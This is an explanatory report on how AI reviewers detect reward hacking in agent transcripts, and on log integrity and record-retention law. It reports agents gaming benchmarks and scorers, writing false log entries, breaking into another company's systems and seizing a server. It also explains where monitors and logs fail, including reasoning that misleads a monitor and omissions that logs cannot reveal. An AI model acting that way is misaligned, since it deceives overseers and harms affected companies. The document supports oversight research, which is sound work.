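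Dubois and colleagues went through this process when their keyword search for refusals failed. They had an AI reviewer sort the transcripts into four groups, from no refusal to persistent refusal. In early trials the reviewer sometimes carried on with the security puzzle instead of judging the transcript, so the researchers had to clarify its task. They warn that reviewers sometimes report things that are not in the transcript. Their remedy is to make the reviewer cite the passage that supports its verdict. A person can then check a flag quickly, but citations don't help with transcripts in which the reviewer found nothing.

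Developers need to cut long transcripts, for example by splitting them into parts or giving the reviewer only the commands. But splitting can separate related evidence. If an agent reads a solution early in a run and copies it 200 commands later, the two steps may end up in different parts.

The score also needs a cut-off. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* set it so that the reviewer wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, then measured how many gamed runs the reviewer caught.

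Finally, people label a set of transcripts and compare their labels with the reviewer's verdicts. Dubois and colleagues recommend that people label the transcripts without seeing the verdicts, and that developers repeat the whole check whenever they change the reviewer's model, because another model may apply the same instructions differently.

### What people found when they checked

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers on four kinds of flaw. The closest to reward hacking was access to the answer, where the agent had information that let it pass without doing the task. This category is broader than gaming because it includes tasks whose instructions give too much away.

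Two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviewed 1,081 transcripts for this flaw. People then graded 333 of them on a severity scale, using written rules and discussing unclear cases. The researchers also tried two ways of combining the models' scores.

| Reviewer | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 16% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 5% | 62% |
| Flag if either model does | 75% | 20% | 37% |
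| Flag on the average score, rounded down | 39% | 4% | 64% |

These rates are much worse than the 90% recall and 1% false alarms assumed earlier for the company with a million logs a day, 20 of them gamed. With GPT-5.4's rates, the company would have to read about 160,000 flagged logs a day, which would take nearly 27,000 hours, to catch 14 of the 20. With Sonnet 4.6's rates, it would read 50,000 logs and catch eight.

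A company could probably do better than this on its own logs. Mohl and colleagues used one set of instructions for several different benchmarks and did not try to maximize any model's performance. Many of the false alarms came from reviewers that misinterpreted the task. They wrongly flagged almost every transcript from a benchmark of hacking exercises, in which the task is to find hidden information. In a customer-service benchmark, GPT-5.4 mistook the ordinary conversation between customer and agent for a leak.

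AI reviewers did better on a larger and easier test. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined six public collections of gamed and honest work into 5,021 cases, keeping each collection's existing labels, some of which came from people and others from fixed rules. The two best models, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, judged 93% of the cases correctly, with false alarm rates of 3.5% and 2.2%. GPT-5 Nano wrongly flagged 35% of honest cases because its suspicion scores tended to be too high.

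Most of those cases were short. Two of the six collections, TRACE and METR's MALT, contain agents working over many steps with tools. On these, the accuracy of the two best models fell from 96% to 80% and 83%, and the share of gamed runs caught by the four strongest models with complete results fell by 25 to 28 percentage points. Quan and colleagues caution that the collections also differ in subject, format and labelling, so the number of steps may not fully explain the drop.

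### Comparing runs side by side

Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) introduced TRACE in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write realistic programming sessions, some gamed and some honest. Three software engineers then reviewed the sessions and rejected about a fifth, leaving 517 transcripts, 249 of them honest.

GPT-5.2 scored highest among the models when they judged transcripts one at a time, at 45%. It scored 63% when it saw a group of transcripts together. The score is an average that combines recall and precision for gamed and honest transcripts, although the paper sometimes describes it as the share of gaming detected. Claude Opus 4.5 gained the most from comparison. It raised no false alarms on single transcripts but missed most of the gaming, and its score rose by 34 points when it judged them in groups of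 ten.

Comparison probably helps because a shortcut can look like ordinary work until the reader sees the work it replaced. A test that always passes may seem harmless on its own, but it stands out next to one that can fail. Similarly, Comrie's team in Victoria could not judge a suspicious run of breath tests until they had timed honest ones.

*The Oversight Gap* (2026) constructs an extreme case in which reviewers must tell two kinds of session apart, but a single session contains nothing that distinguishes them. Reviewers who saw one session were right half the time, no better than guessing. They did better with a pair of sessions and a rule for judging them.

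Comparing runs depends on having honest ones in the group. Deshpande and colleagues found that models were better at identifying the type of gaming when 90% of the group was honest than when 25% was. On a benchmark where an agent games most of the tasks, as Claude Fable 5 did on SWE-bench Pro, a gamed run may look normal. Comparison also requires the reviewer to take in more text at once, which is why Deshpande and colleagues stopped at ten transcripts.

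The 45% may also depend as much on the set-up as on the models. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a cheap model, judged 83% of the combined TRACE and MALT cases correctly in the test by Quan and colleagues. Even if it made no mistakes on MALT, it must have judged roughly two-thirds of the TRACE cases correctly while reading one transcript at a time. The two teams used different models, instructions and scoring, so any accuracy figure for AI reviewers needs to come with a description of their set-up.

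### Long transcripts

Quan and colleagues excluded transcripts of more than 32,000 tokens. This removed 153 cases, all from MALT, and they made up more than a quarter of that collection. Many of the transcripts in the OpenAI inquiry ran to several million tokens, so these accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well AI reviewers read transcripts that long.

Session length affects some models more than others. *The Oversight Gap* tested seven reviewers on artificial sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Two that were nearly perfect on short sessions were barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted this. A developer who tests reviewers on short transcripts, because people can label them quickly, could choose one that fails on the long logs that matter.

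Finding the gaming commands in a transcript is harder than deciding whether it contains gaming. In the 169 gamed transcripts of *Aligning Autoresearch*, GPT-5.6 Sol found on average 69% of the gaming commands, and 55% of the commands it flagged were gaming. This still helps a person checking the verdict, because the typical run had 264 commands and the model narrowed them down to a handful. Every transcript in the test contained gaming, so the test does not show how many commands the model would flag in an honest run.

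To shorten long logs, a model can first select the suspicious passages and then judge only those. Quan and colleagues tested this on 800 cases. They measured how often a reviewer gives a randomly chosen gamed case a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one, where guessing would score 50%. Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 97.7% on whole transcripts and 95.8% on excerpts it had chosen itself. Its score dropped to 87.9% when the weaker GPT-5 Nano chose the excerpts, presumably because Nano had left out some of the evidence.

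### Accepting the agent's account

Deshpande and colleagues read 34 transcripts for each model to see why reviewers had missed gaming. Reviewers sometimes took a user's acceptance of the work as proof that nothing was wrong, when the user had not noticed the shortcut. They sometimes excused gaming because the agent had been open about it. They also dismissed gamed solutions as poor engineering, even when the researchers gave them more pointed instructions.

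This resembles what happened with Claude Mythos 5, whose written reasoning led Anthropic's monitoring system to pass over most of the actions it would otherwise have flagged. Quan and colleagues tested deleting the reasoning before review, with mixed results. Doing so raised a small Qwen model's score from 77.9% to 84.9%, lowered Qwen 3.5 Flash's from 97.7% to 95.0%, and made no difference to GPT-5 Nano's. An agent's reasoning can contain a plan to cheat as well as a justification, and deleting it hides both from the reviewer. Running the reviewer with and without the reasoning would double the computation, but a large difference between the two verdicts, as in the Mythos 5 case, would be a good reason for a person to read the run.

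### What the instructions leave out

An AI reviewer given a list of known tricks will mostly find those tricks. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding an "other" category and asking for an explanation, so that the reviewer can report behaviour that fits none of the descriptions. This may reveal new kinds of gaming, but it still depends on the reviewer flagging the behaviour as odd.

Deshpande and colleagues found that models were much better at recognising mechanical tricks, such as editing a test, than at recognising gaming that depends on context, such as using information the agent should not have had. The engineers did well on both. Some of the most serious cases, including the OpenAI agents' efforts to learn how their scorer worked, depend on context.

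Training a specialist model does not reliably solve the problem. Quan and colleagues trained a small model on five of six collections at a time and tested it on the one left out. Training improved its score on five of the unseen collections, by widely varying amounts, but lowered it from 86.9% to 72.9% on the other. The trained model was also more confident when it failed, with its worst errors further from the truth than before.

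### Mistakes that reviewers share

A second reviewer helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of agents that face optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gave the same verdict on 93.6% of runs. The researchers also compared the models' verdicts with people's on a small set of deliberately difficult runs. On the 25 runs where the person and both models gave clear answers, each model matched the person 19 times.

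The models agreed with each other on 23 of the 25, and in five of those the person disagreed with both. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have been wrong in only one or two. The sample is small, and models are most likely to share mistakes on hard cases, so the rate for ordinary runs should be lower. But a developer who sent a person only the cases where the models disagreed would have missed all five.

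Deshpande and colleagues found something similar on TRACE. Three models from different companies agreed on 90.9% of the transcripts, and three runs of a single model agreed on 90.1%, so using different companies' models apparently added little variety. Dubois and colleagues add that AI reviewers sometimes favour output from their own model or similar ones. This matters most to a company that uses its latest model to check the training of the next.

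### What AI review makes possible

Without AI reviewers, people would read only a small sample of most large transcript collections. Mohl and colleagues' AI reviewers found flaws in CORE-Bench that the researchers believe nobody had reported before. In one task, the agent was supposed to run three programs and read the labels off the resulting chart, but it found the labels in the code that draws the chart and never ran the programs. The researchers say some of the flaws would have been difficult or impossible for people to identify without help.

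The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) increasingly adds this kind of analysis to its test scores, according to its *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. Mohl and colleagues describe the institute's audit of 6,390 transcripts, which found that one model had refused roughly 30% of its tasks. The model had submitted its refusals as answers, so the scores alone would have made it look less capable than it was.

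AI reviewers can also come close to human experts when they have detailed rules to follow. In *ClawTrack* (2026), three experts and Claude Opus 4.8 rated 50 steps of agents' work on four aspects of quality. Their agreement was 0.85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The quality of an agent's work may be easier to judge than whether the agent cheated.

### Counting the misses

A company can estimate how many cases its AI reviewer misses by having people read some of the transcripts it did not flag, as lawyers do when checking a document search. If people read a larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the rest, the company has to weight the results. Suppose the reviewer flags 100 of 1,000 transcripts. People read 50 of the flagged ones and find 30 real cases, then read 90 of the other 900 and find two. Each flagged transcript they read stands for two, and each unflagged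 one for ten, so the estimate is 60 cases caught and 20 missed, a recall of 75%. Without the weighting, the estimate would be 30 out of 32, or 94%.

Mohl and colleagues made this correction with real data. They aimed to read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. People found answer access in 62 of the 333 transcripts they read, and GPT-5.4 had flagged 52 of these, a recall of 84%. Weighting each transcript by the number it represented lowered recall to 70% and the false alarm rate from 30% to 16%.

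Even so, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%. Mohl and colleagues calculate that estimating recall to within about eight points takes around 100 confirmed cases. If one transcript in ten has the flaw, people would have to read about 1,000 at random to find that many. At the company with 20 gamed logs in a million, they would have to read about five million.

Ruling out common gaming takes far less reading. If 5% of runs are gamed and a person recognises gaming four times out of five, each random transcript has a 4% chance of exposing it. The chance of reading 75 transcripts and finding nothing is then below 5%. An AI reviewer that catches only half of the cases would have to read about 120 for the same assurance, provided people check whatever it flags.

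The human labels also contain errors. Mohl and colleagues' graders often had reasonable disagreements about what counted as a flaw, and they could see the reviewers' verdicts while grading the test transcripts. Someone who knows that two models found nothing may read a long transcript less carefully, so the true number of misses could be higher than estimated.

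## Can the record itself be wrong or altered?

A log can mislead even a perfect reader if the software that wrote it was faulty, it left something out, or someone changed it afterwards. British courts sent innocent people to prison based on faulty computer records. Yet people who label transcripts to test an AI reviewer usually assume the transcripts are accurate.

### The Horizon convictions

In 1999 the Post Office introduced Horizon, Fujitsu's accounting system, to keep the books of its local branches. Faults in the software made it look as if money was missing, and many of the sub-postmasters who ran the branches made up the supposed shortfalls from their own savings. The Post Office, which can bring its own prosecutions, took others to court for theft, fraud and false accounting. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports more than 700 convictions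 between 2000 and 2015, while the Law Gazette reports more than 900 between 1999 and 2015. The lower figure comes from an account of the Post Office's own prosecutions, and cases brought by other authorities may explain the gap.

According to Solicitors Journal, evidence to the public inquiry showed that the Post Office knew about bugs a sub-postmaster could not have noticed and did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted. A sub-postmaster could see that Horizon's total was higher than the cash in the branch but had no way to find out why. A court did not establish that Horizon was unreliable until 2019. Judges began overturning convictions in December 2020, and in 2024 Parliament passed an act to quash those that remained.

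A change in the law had made the prosecutions easier. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. The Post Office called this rule "somewhat onerous", Computer Weekly reports. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997, and the rule lapsed in 2000. Courts then presumed that a computer had been working correctly unless someone could show that it might not have been. In the Horizon cases, the Post Office held the evidence that could have shown this.

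Paul Marshall, a barrister, argues that the Law Commission wrongly assumed that most computer errors are either visible to users or caused by their mistakes. The Ministry of Justice, in a statement quoted by BCS, the professional body for computing, instead attributed the convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and thought a different presumption would not have prevented those failures. The ministry has a point, since a prosecutor willing to hide bugs might also have assured a court that there were none. But under the old rule the Post Office would at least have had to give that assurance and defend it.

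### Attempts to change the presumption

In January 2025 the ministry asked for views in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). It wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, but not evidence that a device captures, such as emails and breathalyser readings. Enron's emails and the LIBOR chats would clearly count as captured. An AI agent's transcript is harder to place, because software captures the agent's commands and their results while a model generates the reasoning recorded alongside them. Probable Futures, an academic project, suggested three levels of scrutiny instead, depending on how complex and well regulated the technology is.

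Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, tried twice in 2026 to change the law through a bill on victims and courts. In February she proposed bringing section 69 back, but withdrew the amendment after a debate. In March she proposed a milder version, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). It would have let courts admit computer evidence that nobody challenged or reasonably could challenge, and required them to satisfy themselves that any other computer evidence was reliable. She withdrew this too, on the understanding that the government would address the problem through the rules of criminal procedure. Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the sub-postmasters, said that France, Germany and India all demand more proof of a computer's reliability and their courts still function. He was willing to try the government's route but complained that it left the presumption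 in place.

Some branches used an earlier system, Capture, between 1992 and 2000, and a 2024 report by the advisory firm Kroll found that it was also likely to have been faulty. Lord Beamish said in the same debate that when he first raised the matter, the Post Office said it held no information about Capture. In October 2026 the government announced an independent investigation into the software that branches used before Horizon (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*).

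### Gaps that nobody intended

Horizon recorded shortfalls that did not exist. More often, a log is misleading because something is missing, which can happen without bad intent. Software records only what its programmers told it to record. If it keeps recent entries in memory and saves them in batches, a crash can erase the last few minutes of a session, which may be the ones that matter. Two machines' clocks can disagree, or one machine may not record times, so nobody can put their combined entries in order. A log also omits what people and programs do outside the system that keeps it, such as the requests UBS's traders made aloud.

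Records can also disappear later. Solicitors Journal describes a bug in the English court service's IT that lost or overwrote some evidence and made other evidence appear lost.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, uses an invented firm to show how such gaps affect an audit. The firm claims that a person approves every email its AI agent sends outside the company. Zhao narrows this to a rule that someone can check. For one month's emails with attachments, a person must have approved the recipient and the exact attachment before the agent sent the message. The agent keeps its own log, a separate server stores the approvals, and a mail gateway logs every delivery.

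For one email, the server recorded the approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway recorded the delivery at 10:02:15. All three records match, so the email met the rule. Without the timestamps, an auditor could not have ruled out that the email was delivered before it was approved.

For another email, the agent's log lacks the identifier that would link it to an approval, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. Zhao argues that an auditor should call this case undecidable, because the approval may have been given even though the record doesn't show it. Reporting a violation would be an error, like treating a shortfall recorded in Horizon as money missing from the till.

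The gateway also shows four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's log has only three. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route its log didn't cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Someone reading only the agent's log could not have noticed the discrepancy.

### Chaining the entries together

Preventing later changes is an easier problem, and cryptographers have had good methods for it since the 1990s. These methods rely on a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same fingerprint. With a strong method such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, the computer calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous entry's fingerprint.

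In a toy version, an agent that buys supplies logs three payments, of $40, $85 and $60. Each fingerprint comes from multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the payment and keeping the last two digits, starting from zero. The first fingerprint is 40. The second is 7 × 40 + 85 = 365, which leaves 65, and the third is 7 × 65 + 60 = 515, which leaves 15. An outside party, such as an auditor, writes down the 15.

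Someone now wants to hide the size of the second payment and changes $85 to $25.

| Entry | Original payment | Original fingerprint | Altered payment | Recalculated fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | 40 | $40 | 40 |
| 2 | $85 | 65 | $25 | 05 |
| 3 | $60 | 15 | $60 | 95 |

If he changes only the payment, anyone who recalculates the chain gets 05 where the log has 65. If he also replaces the 65 with 05, the mismatch moves to the third entry, because 7 × 5 + 60 gives 95 and the log has 15. If he replaces that too, the altered log passes every internal check, and only a comparison with the auditor's 15 reveals the change. The same comparison would catch him if he deleted the third entry, which would leave a valid chain of two.

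The toy example has only 100 possible fingerprints, so a forger could soon find false payments that also end in 15. SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible fingerprints, which makes finding a match far harder.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that checks AI agents' permissions and logs each decision in a chain of this kind. A verification program recalculates the chain from the start and reports the first break. Another function supplies the latest fingerprint so that the operator can store it elsewhere, because someone with full control of the database could otherwise rewrite the whole table unnoticed. If an outside party receives the fingerprint only once a day, the operator can still rewrite that day's entries before sending it.

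### The tree used for website certificates

Checking a single entry in a chain is awkward because linking it to the latest fingerprint means recalculating every step after it. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, avoids this by using a tree instead. A certificate is a digital document that lets a browser confirm it has reached the real site. The public logs let a site's owner notice if a company has issued a certificate for the site to an impostor.

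Suppose a log has eight entries. The computer calculates a fingerprint for each entry, then one for each neighbouring pair of fingerprints, which gives four. It repeats this to get two, then a single fingerprint called the root, which the log's operator publishes.

A person can check that entry 3 is in the log with only three other fingerprints: those of entry 4, the pair 1–2 and the group 5–8. She calculates the fingerprint of entry 3 and combines it with each of the three in turn. If the result equals the published root, the entry is in the log and nobody has changed it.

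Each doubling of the log adds one fingerprint to the check. A log of a million entries needs 20, and a log of 481 million, the number of transcripts Anthropic searched, would need 29. The operator can use a similarly short proof to show that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order. *NovaFabric* (2026), which proposes sealing the records of AI agents' runs in this way, credits the computer scientists Crosby and Wallach with an efficient design for both kinds of proof.

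The tree also suits confidential records, because an auditor can confirm that one transcript is genuine without receiving any of the others. But a dishonest operator could give different people different roots, so recipients need to compare the roots they were given.

### What a verified log leaves open

If an outside party holds the latest fingerprint, nobody can alter, delete or reorder the earlier entries without detection. The check does not show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the Post Office had chained Horizon's entries in this way, the false shortfalls would have passed the check, and a jury might have found them more convincing.

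The check also cannot establish that the log is complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident recorder for AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Zhao proves that adding signatures does not help. Suppose an agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In a second case, it also sends a third email without approval but logs only the first two. The two logs are identical, so no method that reads only the log can distinguish the two cases. Signing the log, chaining it and giving its fingerprint to an outsider would produce the same results in both.

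A log can therefore prove a violation more easily than it can prove there was none. In Zhao's example, one email without an approval refutes the firm's claim if the approval server's records are complete. To support the claim, the auditor needs an independent record that would have revealed any unapproved email. Zhao's proof assumes that agents and their operators may leave things out of a log but never invent an action. That is generous, since OpenAI's agents wrote false entries in some of their transcripts in July 2026.

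### Who has to write the record

An AI agent's harness, the software that runs the agent and connects the model to its tools, normally writes the agent's log too. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in every one, only the harness wrote the log. If someone disputes what happened in a run, an auditor has nothing to check that log against.

The researchers ran five harnesses on fourteen tasks and gave the records to a panel of people and to AI models from three companies. Readers could often tell from the record what had gone wrong, in up to nine out of ten runs. They were much worse at noticing when the record was false. The best reader noticed only half of the alterations the researchers had made, and the two readers best at naming the fault could not tell what a harness had left out.

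The researchers kept a separate ledger of everything passed between the harness and the model. Comparing the two records showed what the harness's log had omitted and what it had added. Zhao reports that a hash chain over the harness's own log caught none of the 28 omissions and fabrications the researchers planted, while the separate ledger caught all 28.

How independent a record's keeper must be depends on who or what is being checked. For an agent, a log it cannot write to may be enough, although OpenAI's agents took control of an internal server that they were not supposed to control. Checking a harness requires a record from another system, such as the mail gateway. An outsider checking the company needs more than that, because the company also runs the gateway. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about tamper-evident logs, which still require trust in the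 operator if the operator runs them. The best evidence would then come from people who deal with the company, such as the recipients of its emails. Hugging Face's own records of the July break-in were of this kind.

### Standards for agents' logs

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to keep logs automatically, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Zhao points out that the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, or who should write them. Two technical standards on logging were nearly finished in autumn 2026. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft, and the European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval at the end of September.

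The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, is also discussing several proposals. A working group's draft on agents' permissions, AIMS, requires tamper-evident audit records. Its minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as an email's recipient, so a log could meet the minimum and still not let an auditor apply Zhao's rule. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for agents' logs, with a SHA-256 chain and optional signatures. Drafts like these expire after six months unless renewed, and the IETF asks people to cite them only as work in progress.

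*AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026) comes closer to a log written independently of the agent. The platform that issues an agent's identity would sign the log entries, and the agent would have no access to the signing key. Hood claims that the agent could not forge, alter or omit its own records. But the entries cover only the agent's creation, changes in its status and the withdrawal of its identity, so they would not show what the agent did during a task, including whether it had gamed its score.

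## Who decides which records are kept, and who may read them?

A draft standard like AGTP-LOG can specify what goes into an agent's log, but someone still has to decide how long to keep the log and who may read it. For most business records, the company that made them decides. Lawmakers and courts have narrowed that choice for auditors, brokers and companies facing lawsuits, often after records had disappeared. AI companies have more freedom, and what the public learned about the incidents of 2026 depended largely on what OpenAI and Anthropic chose to release.

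### The shredding at Arthur Andersen

Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, required staff to keep one central file supporting each audit and discard the rest. They were supposed to stop discarding papers once someone threatened to sue. On 10 October 2001 a partner, Michael Odom, told a training meeting that if staff destroyed papers under this policy and somebody sued the next day, "that's great", because anything of interest would be gone.

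Within a week Enron had announced its large quarterly loss and the SEC had written to ask it for documents. Andersen had a copy of that letter by 19 October. On 23 October David Duncan, the partner who led the Enron audit, told his team to follow the document policy. The team shredded papers and deleted files until the SEC served Andersen with a subpoena on 8 November. Duncan's secretary then emailed "No more shredding" to the team.

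In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of corruptly persuading its staff to keep documents from an official proceeding. The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in May 2005 because the trial judge had told jurors they could convict even if Andersen honestly believed it was acting lawfully, and had not required prosecutors to connect the shredding to any particular proceeding. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that companies commonly adopt retention policies partly to keep information from others, including the government. He added that a manager may, in ordinary circumstances, tell staff to follow a valid policy.

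The ruling, like the later one by Britain's Supreme Court on Tom Hayes, left open whether a properly directed jury would have convicted the defendant. Prosecutors dropped the case against Andersen that November, but the firm had already stopped auditing public companies in 2002 and lost nearly all of its 28,000 American staff.

Section 802 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in July 2002, made it a crime to destroy or falsify a record in order to obstruct a federal investigation, with a maximum sentence of 20 years. The law applies even if the investigation has not begun, as long as the person destroying the record has it in mind. The section also required auditors to keep their working papers for five years, and the SEC's rules extended this to seven.

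Prosecutors still have to prove intent. A company that deletes all its chats after 30 days, before anyone suspects anything, does not break section 802, even if one of those chats was the only proof that someone had gamed a figure.

### Messages that brokers must keep

Brokers have less choice about what to keep, because SEC Rule 17a-4 requires them to keep communications about their business for at least three years, and to keep them easily accessible for the first two. For a long time, brokers that stored these records electronically had to use a format that nobody could overwrite. Since 2023 they have been able to use a system that logs every change instead, which serves the same purpose as the tamper-evident logs that engineers now propose for AI agents.

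The rule depends on staff using the firm's own systems, and many moved their conversations to WhatsApp and personal text messages. The SEC fined JPMorgan's brokerage $125 million for this in December 2021. In September 2022 it fined 16 firms a total of $1.1 billion, among them Barclays, Deutsche Bank and UBS, whose recorded messages had revealed the requests about LIBOR. The SEC found that supervisors responsible for preventing this were also using private apps.

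By January 2025 the SEC's penalties for failing to keep messages had passed $2 billion, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission had added more than $1 billion. Regulators did not have to show that any lost message concealed fraud, because failing to keep it was the offence. Defenders of the fines could say that nobody can prove what a missing message contained, so waiting for proof of fraud would reward the firms that kept least. Critics said the sums bore little relation to any harm. In 2024 two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, urged the agency to reconsider its approach.

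The SEC announced its last large round of these fines a week before the change of administration in January 2025. Its new leadership has since argued that the cases identified no direct harm to investors, and said it wants to concentrate on fraud. Rule 17a-4 still requires firms to keep messages, but it loses much of its effect if staff do not expect anyone to check their phones.

### Google's disappearing chats

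No rule like Rule 17a-4 applied to Google, and its internal chat system deleted many conversations after 24 hours unless an employee changed the setting. But American law requires a company that expects a lawsuit to preserve relevant evidence, and Google left employees to decide which chats were relevant.

Two judges responded differently to Google's deletion of employee chats. In a case brought by the games company Epic, Judge James Donato found in March 2023 that Google had intended to keep the chats out of the litigation. He later told the jury it could infer that the deleted messages would have hurt Google, and in December 2023 the jury found for Epic. In the US government's case over internet search, Judge Amit Mehta ruled against Google in August 2024 but did not penalize it for the deletions, because doing so would not have changed his conclusions. He warned that Google might not avoid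 a penalty in the next case. By then, Google had changed its system to keep the chats of employees whose records it was legally required to preserve.

Letting a jury assume that missing records would have hurt a company's case gives the company a reason to keep them. But this works only after someone has sued and knows that the records should exist, so it does little to help anyone detect gaming.

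### What AI laws require companies to keep

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires logging in high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, throughout their working life. The logs must help people identify risks and help the supplier and the organisation using the system monitor it. The Act lists minimum contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Their logs must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the data that produced a match, and who checked the result.

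Under Article 19, suppliers must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Both rules cover only logs under the organisation's control, and apply unless another law, especially data-protection law, sets a different period. Under Article 21, a supplier must also give a regulator access to the logs on reasoned request.

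The EU has delayed these duties, which would have begun in August 2026, until 2 December 2027 at the earliest.

Six months is short compared with the delays in the cases described so far. Anthropic found the January break-in by Claude Opus 4.6 in August, so a company that kept transcripts for only six months could have deleted the transcript before finding it. The Act requires suppliers to keep a system's technical documentation for ten years, so a regulator arriving after three years would find a description of how the system was meant to work, but perhaps no record of what it did.

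The logging duties would not have covered the January run anyway, because the Act generally exempts testing before a system goes on the market. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must separately track, document and report serious incidents. This duty helps once a company has recognised an incident, but it sets no minimum period for keeping ordinary transcripts in which nobody has yet noticed a problem.

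California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. A company that removes trade secrets from a document before publishing it must keep the complete version for five years. The law does not set a period for keeping agents' transcripts, even those that show an agent attacking another company. California's rules on employment discrimination, by contrast, require employers to keep data from automated hiring tools for four years, which may include records of how software ranked a job applicant.

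New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep records of their safety tests, detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them, for as long as the model was in use and five years afterwards. New York then amended the Act to follow California's law more closely. The amended Act will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

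### Customers who want no record

Businesses that use an AI model through its developer's systems can sometimes have the developer keep none of their data, if they ask and the developer agrees. This is usually called zero data retention. OpenAI, for example, has by default kept business users' inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to check for abuse, but has let customers it approves opt out.

Hospitals, law firms and banks have good reasons to ask AI developers not to store their conversations, since a prompt may contain a patient's history or a client's secrets. But the developer then can't search those conversations when it learns of a new kind of misbehaviour. Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts only because it had stored them.

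The customer can still keep its own log of what the agent did, but whether it does may depend on the people whose results the agent helps produce. If the police chief described earlier used an agent to classify burglary reports, his department could choose a service that stored nothing and not save the agent's work itself. An auditor would then have only the monthly total, even though nobody had destroyed any evidence.

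### The case against keeping everything

European privacy law treats long retention as a harm in itself. The General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. Someone's conversation with a chatbot about an illness is still private, even if an investigator might later want to use it to count how often the chatbot lied.

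Stored logs are also a target for thieves, because transcripts often contain passwords, private files and descriptions of how to break into particular systems. OpenAI's agents posted working Hugging Face credentials on their message board, so any other attacker with a copy of the board could have used the credentials until Hugging Face cancelled them.

Storing text is fairly cheap, but protecting it, controlling who reads it and deciding what can be released cost much more, as FERC's long privacy review of the Enron documents showed.

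A lawsuit against OpenAI brought these objections into court. The New York Times and other publishers accused the company of infringing copyright, and wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence of what the chatbot reproduced. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The Times had argued that people who used ChatGPT to get round its paywall might be especially likely to delete those conversations.

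The order overrode users' choices to delete chats, which OpenAI normally removed within 30 days. It did not cover ChatGPT's large-company and university services or customers with zero data retention. OpenAI called it a sweeping and unnecessary demand that conflicted with its privacy promises. The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June. In October 2025 the court ended the duty to preserve new conversations, effective 26 September, but the conversations OpenAI had already set aside remained available for the case.

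The parties then argued over who would read the preserved chats. They had agreed on a sample of 20 million out of tens of billions of conversations, with identifying details removed. OpenAI later offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work, saying that more than 99.99% had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025 Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. One reason was that conversations containing none of the publishers' text could still matter to OpenAI's defence, which concerned how people used ChatGPT in general.

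OpenAI's proposed keyword search would have protected more users' privacy, but it would have let OpenAI decide how to search for evidence against itself. A keyword search also finds only what its author thought to look for, as the lawyers in Blair and Maron's study learned. The court chose a random sample, with names removed and limits on who could see it. This avoids that problem but still exposes millions of irrelevant conversations to strangers.

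### What METR asked for, and what it got

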